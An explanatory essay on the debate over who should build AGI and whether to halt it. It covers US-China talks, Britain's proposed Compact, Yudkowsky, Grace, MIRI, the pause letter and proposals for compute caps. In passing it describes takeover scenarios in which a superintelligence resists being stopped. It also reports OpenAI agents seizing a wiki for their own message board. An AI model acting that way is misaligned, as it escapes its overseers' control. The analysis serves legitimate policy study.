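The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Later that month they agreed to make the talks a formal dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange planned for November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

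An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, for example if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without its owner's knowledge. The channel would leave each country free to build whatever it liked. Neither quoted statement mentions a shared laboratory, joint ownership or a limit on training.

Britain wanted a broader agreement. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The AI Security Institute warned at the same time that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,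 calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Burnham hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), listed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
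- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Under Ho and colleagues' scheme, most of these jobs would fall to a commission or a governance organisation. The Compact would not create anything like the Collaborative, and the guardrails do not cover who should build AGI. The first guardrail could still greatly affect builders, because a government that took it literally might have to stop a company whose system nobody could reliably control.

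Britain planned to seek this international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that the effort needed the United States and China to join. The AI Security Institute was due to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Before his announcement, Burnham had asked Dario Amodei and Hassabis what their research showed and what governments should do. He also offered AI companies the Institute's help in evaluating their models, which implied that the companies would keep building them.

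## 2021 to 2026: the case that no institution should build it yet

In 2017 Yudkowsky could still describe an AGI project he would trust, though he thought no real one came close. By 2021 he doubted that even a good project could prevent a catastrophe. That September he answered questions in an online chat with invited, mostly anonymous participants, and an edited transcript came out in November.

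### Why a careful builder would not be enough

Yudkowsky still expected the first developer to have an AGI that it could not yet run safely at full power. Making it safe would take years, if anyone could do it, and somebody else would have AGI within three months to two years. He imagined DeepMind getting there first and holding back. If nobody stole the code, another company would follow about a year later, and if that company was Anthropic, it might also hold back. But then Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies would get the technology. In one example, Chinese, Russian and French spies all steal a copy. China and Russia decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, which run it, and everyone dies.

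The careful developer would therefore have to use its own AGI to stop the others. Yudkowsky thought only a very powerful system could do that, such as one that designs molecular machines. He thought people could not check such designs for hidden dangers, so they would have to know that the AI was trustworthy before using them. One participant suggested using AI only for narrow tasks that people could check, and building up from there. Yudkowsky replied that somebody would end the world with stolen code decades before the slower method worked.

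Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about states. He saw nothing useful that could come from "a handful of major governments who aren't willing to start nuclear wars". When a participant said this sounded like a failure of coordination, Yudkowsky replied that the world would never coordinate well enough to stop everyone, so in practice the problem was technical.

He no longer had confidence in any possible builder, but he had found no alternative policy and was not yet calling for a ban. When someone asked about making the public afraid of AGI research, he asked what the delay would be for, "if we all die at the end". He predicted that officials would turn public fear into an argument for building their own AGI first. He still wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries secret, and he advised people to cooperate with Hassabis, or whoever else was ahead, if that person did not want to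 destroy the world.

His reasoning depends on two guesses: that alignment takes longer than any leader's head start, and that only a dangerously powerful AI could restrain the leader's rivals. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who agreed to let MIRI use his name, accepted most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was much more optimistic. He thought mathematical proof could keep powerful systems within limits.

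### The 2022 argument about slowing down

If nobody could build AGI safely, the obvious response was to try to stop people from building it, as Bill Joy had proposed in 2000, but few people in AI safety were trying. In 2022 Scott Alexander explained why, after comparing the field to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties.

Alexander described an alliance between AI companies and safety researchers that both sides valued. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Safety researchers also hoped to recruit from the wider field of AI, where a campaign against AI research would make them unpopular. Alexander shared the common worry that pressure would mainly slow the more careful companies. Using invented dates, he asked readers to choose between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China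 in 2048, though he admitted that a delay of thirty years might change the answer. He considered a coalition with trade unions and privacy campaigners, and rules that would let only three large companies research AGI, very slowly. But he called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim". He thought an agreement with China sounded really hard, but when policy specialists asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point.

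That December, Grace (2022) objected in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who had spent fifteen years on a goal as ambitious as designing a godlike, perfectly good AI dismissed a slowdown because it would mean coordinating too many people. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have also avoided cloning humans, and they did not need a treaty to do so.

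Grace also questioned whether AI was an arms race. She imagined two players who each own 10 units and can spend 1 unit to build. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In what she called a suicide race, everyone loses everything if either player builds. The table gives one player's payoffs in both games, and in a third where building carries a 50% chance of extinction.

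| Choices | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| You build, rival holds back | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| You hold back, rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, a player does better to build in the arms race and to hold back in the suicide race. In the third game, each player does best to copy the other, so a promise to hold back can work if both sides believe it. With these payoffs, the third game applies whenever the chance of extinction is between 45% and 90%.

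Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and the result depends heavily on one of them. In her game, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction costs 100 units instead of 10, copying the other player becomes the best policy once the risk passes about 8%. Two governments could therefore agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about racing, because only one of them considers its rival's victory almost as bad as extinction.

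She also answered Alexander's worry about careful companies. In a more detailed model, a player who put all its effort into safety gave up any chance of winning, but half of its safety work also helped the reckless rival. With some plausible-looking numbers, putting everything into safety was still the best choice. She added that people who said "we" would lose the race usually meant the United States or the AI safety community. If the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China could propose that both slow down.

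Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that a delay might make the eventual danger worse. He argued that computers would keep improving during a slowdown, so a misaligned AI built afterwards would have more hardware to exploit and an easier time taking over. This is an argument against a pause that does not restrict chip production. A later review of *Let's think* (2022) on the Alignment Forum ranked the essay among the most important posts of the year, but the reviewer feared that campaigning alongside people with other complaints about AI would make honest discussion harder.

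### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's answer

The argument became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, two weeks earlier. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first wave of signatures, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

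The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories did not want to leave decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders", but they expected the same companies to continue building AI afterwards.

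No leading developer paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, the month he signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports that Musk later indicated he had joined the race because it would happen without him. Altman had used similar reasoning in 2015 when he proposed what became OpenAI.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years, and that six more months would not make any existing plan work. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.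 He might have exempted AIs trained only on biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the rule. He called AGI a technology "which can have no true owner", so it made no difference to him whether a company, an army or an alliance built it.

Yudkowsky also wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter saw this as a warning of where crude calculations about the greater good can lead. Yudkowsky replied to his critics that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that a nuclear power's threats should not protect its data centre. He argued that any law or treaty rests on force, and that it is safer to say in advance what would provoke an attack. He cited Israel's 1981 strike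 on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, but conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them.

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that a ban would only put people who ignored it ahead. In 2023 he answered that a coalition could use force against them. He did not expect any coalition to do so, and called the proposal a last resort.

### MIRI changes its purpose

MIRI followed him. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it had spent the previous year moving towards policy and public communication. MIRI, which was founded to build AGI, now wanted the major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

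MIRI's leaders made the decision because two of their expectations had changed. The research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed by 2020, and they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. They had also found the public and politicians more receptive than they expected. Yudkowsky's article was *TIME*'s most-read page for a week, and Bourgon heard the majority leader ask attendees at a US Senate forum to estimate the chance of doom. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it looked better to him than any other plan.

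As a first step, MIRI proposed an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if governments later decided to. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares this approach with three others: a US national project, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects. An off switch requires less of governments than a halt, because they can build it before they agree on how dangerous AI is.

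One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change and said so in the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and would do more good by helping to write safety standards and persuading the companies' decision-makers. An outside commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work that might have helped.

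MIRI has never wanted the halt to be permanent. Its leaders think it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people more intelligent first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and have those people solve alignment. One commenter objected that a person made superhumanly intelligent and left running for millions of subjective years might accidentally destroy everyone. People would then have to choose whom to enhance, much as they now have to choose who should build AGI.

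### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to a general audience in a book published in September 2025. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. AI can become far more capable than people, and leading companies are trying to make it so.
2. Developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read its goals in those numbers.
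3. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks gives it goals of its own, and these will almost certainly differ from what its makers intended.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would want the resources people depend on and would not let people stop it. People would lose the conflict.
5. Nobody could learn from a failure and try again, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

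They conclude that if any company or group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare's review). They therefore argue that nobody should build it and that governments must make sure nobody does.

These premises don't depend on the builder's motives. If the premises are true, a charity and a dictatorship would get the same result, and most of the earlier arguments about accountability and national rivalry no longer matter. But the conclusion covers only present methods, so it might not apply to a future builder with a much better understanding of AI.

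Critics mostly disputed the third premise or the certainty of the whole argument. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, describes a large field of safety researchers who share many of its worries but not its conclusion. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book relies on parables and analogies where it needs evidence. They have a stake in the answer because they run a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they acknowledge that critics say their work will destroy the world. But their complaint is a fair response to a claim that everyone will die. Tests on weaker AIs can't do much to support the third premise if no result could count against it.

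MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, since governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The book's policy could therefore be right even if its odds are wrong. This argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks a halt would bring large dangers of its own.

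### Tools without AGI

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different limit. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the best humans. He wants to prevent that combination and allow systems that lack at least one of the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins excels at only one task. A very knowledgeable system that only answers questions could also be acceptable.

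He would enforce this in two ways. To prevent superintelligence, governments would cap the computing used to produce any AI model at 10²⁷ operations and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. To discourage AGI, which might fit under these caps, he would make developers strictly liable for any harm from systems with all three properties, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

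In "Engineering the future", a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre recommends that public and nonprofit developers build the permitted tools alongside companies. He also recommends an American "Apollo project" for secure AI in place of a Manhattan Project for AGI. He doubts that open models would spread power much, and notes that users can usually remove the models' safeguards.

The line between a tool and an AGI is hard to enforce. Aguirre admits that a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. A customer could do this by giving a question-answering model access to other software and telling it to keep working until it finishes a job. His liability rules would have to cover that customer as well as the original developer. Otherwise, the developer could sell a general and capable system and leave others to make it autonomous.

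### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in force until both of these conditions held:

1. Researchers had reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. Superintelligence also had "strong public buy-in".

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. More than 134,000 people had signed by 2026. The second condition, which was new to this debate, meant that even a proof of safety would not be enough if the public did not want superintelligence.

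Signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. In remarks reproduced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible because the text does not specify who would judge the consensus or measure public support. It also leaves open who may build superintelligence once there is consensus and public support.

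In a poll the institute released alongside the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure from the 5% who supported the existing lack of regulation, but a person can want more regulation and still want America to win the race.

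The proposals differ in how much they would stop and for how long.

| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue | When it could restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Other AI research | After at least six months |
| Yudkowsky in *TIME*, 2023 | All large training runs | Perhaps AI for biology | No date |
| Aguirre, 2025 | AGI and superintelligence | Powerful tools | After careful study and a global discussion |
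| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Everything short of it, including AGI | When both conditions hold |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Existing models and narrow AI | When alignment is well established and misuse is under control |

### Two camps, or more

In a forum post that October, Tegmark used the statement to divide the field into two camps and asked AI safety people which they belonged to. One camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, because of commercial pressure or China, and would like their own company or country to do it first. The other says not to race. He noted that the heads of the leading companies had signed the 2023 extinction statement but not this one.

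The division fits those executives fairly well but many other people badly. In Grace's third game, a sensible player holds back if the rival does and builds if the rival builds, and so belongs to both camps. Anthropic similarly said it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Somebody can also prefer a halt, expect it to fail, and work on making the race less deadly. In a discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, one commenter thought developers might have about three years to study AIs of near-human ability before superintelligence arrived. The commenter asked whether an extra year of work would do more good by improving the odds in that window or by making a pause more likely. People who agree about who should build superintelligence could answer that question differently.

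Tegmark's question exposes one real disagreement. The belief that superintelligence is inevitable is a forecast that people at the leading companies help to fulfill.

### Whether a halt could hold

Scher and colleagues tried to answer the objection that if some developers halt, others will build AGI anyway. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition of nearly every state, and to use sanctions or stronger measures against any that refuse to join.

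The proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Its limit for banned runs is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies and university laboratories. Intelligence agencies would search for chips already sold, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the machines.

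Controlling chips would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over six years, a training run at their limit could match one a thousand times larger today. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to develop dangerous AI, making the lone hacker whom Yudkowsky once described a concern again. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on more capable general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

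Scher and colleagues admit that these powers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that superintelligence built under present conditions would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made, if anyone could control it. That is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far away, or that several companies would share it, would have to accept decades of surveillance to prevent an outcome they consider less likely. Scher and colleagues also concede that the necessary political will does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps.

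*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, argues that forecasts are too unreliable for governments to wait until AI looks more dangerous. Between 2021 and 2023, users of the prediction site Metaculus moved their estimate for the first general AI from 2049 to 2033. Scher and colleagues add that a halt becomes harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model, because inspectors would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it.

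A long halt would also postpone whatever good AGI could do. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would come later, and calls this a real drawback. He argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". This is plausible for a delay of five years, but most people who are now old or seriously ill would die during the decades-long halt planned for by Scher and colleagues. They can answer that a catastrophe would kill the same people sooner. Whether a halt is worth the delay depends on the chance of catastrophe, how much a halt would reduce it, and how much of the benefit narrower tools could provide in the meantime.

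A halt would not settle who eventually builds AGI, though Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious project under global monitoring as one condition for lifting the halt they propose.

### A lawsuit to stop five companies

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, Claims Journal reported. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which governments had not done. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

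Those warnings had helped the companies present themselves as the responsible people to build AGI, and the nonprofits were now using them as evidence that nobody should be selling it. Unlike Musk's case, which had been about promises made to one charity, the nonprofits' case challenged the business itself, regardless of how any company was founded.

A judge would have to decide whether a law written for ordinary commercial misconduct applies to harm that has not yet happened. Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants, so Chinese developers and any American company that the nonprofits had not sued could carry on.

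## Assumptions that lasted through the changes

People who changed their minds about who should build AGI often kept the beliefs behind their first choice. Yudkowsky, for example, rejected one builder after another but still expected that a single AI could overpower the world. Before 2010, critics challenged six of the seven beliefs below, but the people making plans usually heard the objections and carried on. Hardly anyone examined the belief that the builder would be American or an American ally.

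### A small group could afford to build AGI

The Singularity Institute's first plan depended on this belief. Hibbard disputed it in 2003, but it survived in weaker forms until OpenAI's founders gave it up in 2017. Much later, Anthropic's accounts showed that the company had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

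| Year | Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Definitely reaching the Singularity |
| 2003 | Hibbard | $5 billion | One computer of the kind that would run the most powerful AIs |
| 2015 | OpenAI's founders | $1 billion | Funding announced for the whole nonprofit |
| 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion | All the hardware for AGI |
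| 2026 | Anthropic | $895.4 billion | Spending commitments |

These sums measure different things, and the last is not the price of one AGI, because Anthropic will use many of its computers to serve customers over several years. But its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 alone were $17.5 billion, more than Sutskever expected all the hardware for AGI to cost. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows how quickly such commitments can build up. The full bill may be larger, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments that the stated total excludes.

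A lone developer with no customers or rivals might spend far less. But anyone who wants to be first has to keep up with the other leading companies, and the commitments show how much that costs.

Small groups had a chance of finding the method. Transformer argues that a university laboratory could in theory have made the technical breakthrough behind GPT, as OpenAI did in 2018. But turning it into today's systems took far more money than a university has.

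AGI may also become cheap to build later. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a system that costs $10 billion to train now would cost about $14 million to train six years from now. A small group could then afford to build AGI, though long after the first builder did.

### Someone will build it anyway, so a careful builder should be first

Joy doubted in 2000 that anyone had to build dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered him in 2001 with the first half of this argument, that someone will build AGI. Altman added the second half, that we should therefore build it, when he proposed OpenAI in 2015, and Musk later gave a similar reason for joining the race. The second half doesn't follow from the first alone. Being first must also give the careful builder some way to make later builders safer, and the attempt must not bring AGI forward so much that everyone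 has less time. The step from "someone will" to "so we should" received much less attention than the first half until Grace's essay in 2022.

Many AI researchers also think AGI is inevitable. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, of researchers who had recently published AI papers. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey can't show which view came first, and respondents were left to decide for themselves what AGI meant.

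Americans also tend to expect developers to build AGI, but this doesn't seem to lead most of them to support building it now. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Bryson Gillette poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement, surveyed 2,000 adults about AI at the level of human experts. Three-quarters expected developers to build it, but 56% thought developers should never build it, or should build it only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Only 17% supported continued development under current conditions.

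Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, call the field's reasoning technological determinism. They say people begin with some probability that AGI will exist and end up treating its existence as a fixed fact that limits every other policy. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they propose asking instead what kinds of AI people want and "by whom they should be developed under what constraints".

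Müller and Spielkamp's criticism of determinism fits Altman's 2015 email well, since he briefly dismissed the possibility of stopping AI, but it fits supporters of a halt poorly. They cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* as a pessimistic example of determinism, but the article asked governments to stop the development of AGI. Yudkowsky doubted that they would, which is different from thinking it impossible.

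The forecast looks sound, since no leading developer had dropped out by December 2026. But people who made it founded OpenAI and xAI, and the same reasoning helped to justify Anthropic. Google, Facebook and Chinese companies would probably have pursued AGI without those three labs, though nobody can say how much later they would have got this far.

### Founders' intentions will survive growth and outside capital

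Yudkowsky decided against a start-up in 2000 partly because of what investors would demand, and Hibbard warned in 2003 that an AI's owners would choose its values. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took outside money anyway. They tried to protect their aims with contracts, boards and trusts, but several of these protections failed under pressure.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it would face financial pressure even if its trust worked perfectly. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of what it had promised to spend.

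Revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, so the company may not need 13 years, and it could try to renegotiate some contracts. But it probably has to keep growing to meet its commitments, and growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. A founder who wanted to stop developing new models for a year would have to explain how the company would keep its customers and pay its suppliers.

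Some of the founders' intentions seem to have survived. The same quarter's costs included $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. That is a large sum, but it is much easier for a rich company to donate money than to give up opportunities to earn it.

### The builder's identity decides the outcome

Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to take charge. Such preferences matter most if the builder can direct the system. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that a badly designed AI would endanger everyone, and a few of the specialists at AGI-09 thought a bad outcome was likely no matter who built it. Later planners accepted the warning in general, but often ignored it when they compared builders.

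The benefit of choosing a generous builder depends on how likely the builder is to keep control of the AGI. Suppose that an AGI under control is worth 1 if its builder is generous and 0.2 if its builder is selfish, and that an AGI out of control is worth nothing. If either builder has a 90% chance of keeping control, choosing the generous one gains 0.72 on average. If the chance is 5%, it gains only 0.04. Replacing that generous builder with an equally generous one whose precautions raised the chance of control to 15% would gain more, 0.10.

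The numbers are invented, but they separate good intentions from carefulness, which people tend to treat as one quality when they call a builder trustworthy. Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on the same distinction in 2008. It also matters when comparing a company with a government, because the one with better intentions may be less careful.

A developer's character has not been enough to ensure control of even today's systems, which are weaker than AGI. OpenAI's founders wanted it to be a safer developer than Google. In September 2026, The Information reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a largely defunct German wiki and turned it into their own message board. A more careful developer might have prevented this, but one with kinder aims and the same precautions probably would not have.

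### There will be one winner

Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage depends on one project getting far enough ahead, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, every race has a single winner. Hanson had argued at length against the single-winner assumption in 2008, so the field knew of the alternative. Many later plans still treated being first as what mattered.

So far no developer has pulled far ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if American developers paused. Prices also suggest close competition, since a company far ahead would have less reason to cut them. According to Nolan, Anthropic's filing shows that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic may have charged less because competitors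 were cutting their own prices.

The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs three to eight years apart, and Yudkowsky's 2017 standard for a good AGI project required a two-year lead. A company with a six-month lead that stopped to check a dangerous system would have little time before a rival had one about as capable.

So far, events have fit Hanson's view better, but they don't settle the dispute. Companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so outsiders may underestimate the leader's advantage. Yudkowsky's argument was also mainly about what happens once AIs do most of the work of improving AI. If research then moved ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's speed.

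Differences in money and chips could also widen the gap. In September 2026, The Information reported that the Chinese company ByteDance had secured a $30 billion loan as its spending on AI grew. Anthropic's commitments are about thirty times as large, though long contracts are not directly comparable to a loan. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was planning a large order of Huawei chips, but component shortages threatened to delay it.

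### The builder will be American or an ally

American advocates of a national project usually asked how to stay ahead of China, and much less often what people in China or elsewhere wanted. Even MacAskill's international plan has only the United States and its allies as founders. But Yudkowsky meant Coherent Extrapolated Volition to give the same result whether Americans or Chinese built the AI, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore as the site of the laboratory they proposed.

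American companies have led so far, but a Chinese company could catch up within months, so an American victory is not certain. American control of chips also affects who can compete. The Information reported that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi and outside the alliance, was considering American ownership to protect its access to chips.

Chinese leaders have objected to a monopoly by those now ahead in AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. His argument for sharing AI more widely also suits China's interests, since American export controls keep it from buying the best chips. Some Chinese scientists have supported limits on everyone who builds AI. In March 2024, a group including the computer scientist Andrew Yao met Western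 colleagues in Beijing and agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Researchers' backgrounds also affect which builders they trust. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents with a first degree from China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than respondents with an American degree did, and saw less difference between the two groups of companies. But so few respondents worked in China that the main comparison excluded their ratings of the Chinese and American militaries.

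The Chinese-educated researchers also cared more than the European-educated ones about reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China. On average, they rated the issue's importance at 2.26 out of 3, compared with 1.59 for the European-educated researchers and 1.90 for the American-educated ones. The American public rated it at 2.52 in an earlier survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have taken the risk seriously but doubted that companies and governments could manage it.

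Confidence in companies is much higher in many non-Western countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covered 47 countries. In China, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, more than 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. In a group of Western countries that included the United States and Britain, the figures ranged from 46% to 60%. The survey question named American and Chinese companies together, so the answers don't show which country's companies people preferred. People may also avoid criticising powerful institutions in countries where that is risky. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia were the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI. An argument for an international project that starts from the world's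 distrust of companies and governments therefore relies on a largely Western opinion.

Americans disagree about whether their country has to lead in AI. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said that being the leader was important.

### Experts may choose without public consent

Yudkowsky in 2000 and Altman in 2015 each wanted a handful of people to decide for everyone. Hibbard complained in 2003 that the Institute had contempt for democracy, but his objection had little effect on later plans. For years, nobody in the field measured what the public wanted.

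In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked the American public how much they trusted various institutions to develop and manage AI, in a survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019). Pollsters interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a representative sample of 2,000, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues put similar questions to machine learning researchers, and 524 of the 3,030 they contacted (17%) replied. Respondents scored each institution from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

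Two newer American surveys asked more directly who should decide. Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

| Survey | Most trusted | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI, US public, 2018 | University researchers and the US military, about half of respondents each | 44% for technology companies in general; Facebook came last |
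| Zhang and colleagues, researchers, 2019 | Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN, each above 2 out of 3 | Moderate trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft; low trust in Facebook and Chinese companies |
| Bryson Gillette, US public, 2025 | International scientific organisations, then national regulators | Fourth |
| Anthropic, US public, 2025 | Independent experts, 43% | 15%, the lowest of any institution |

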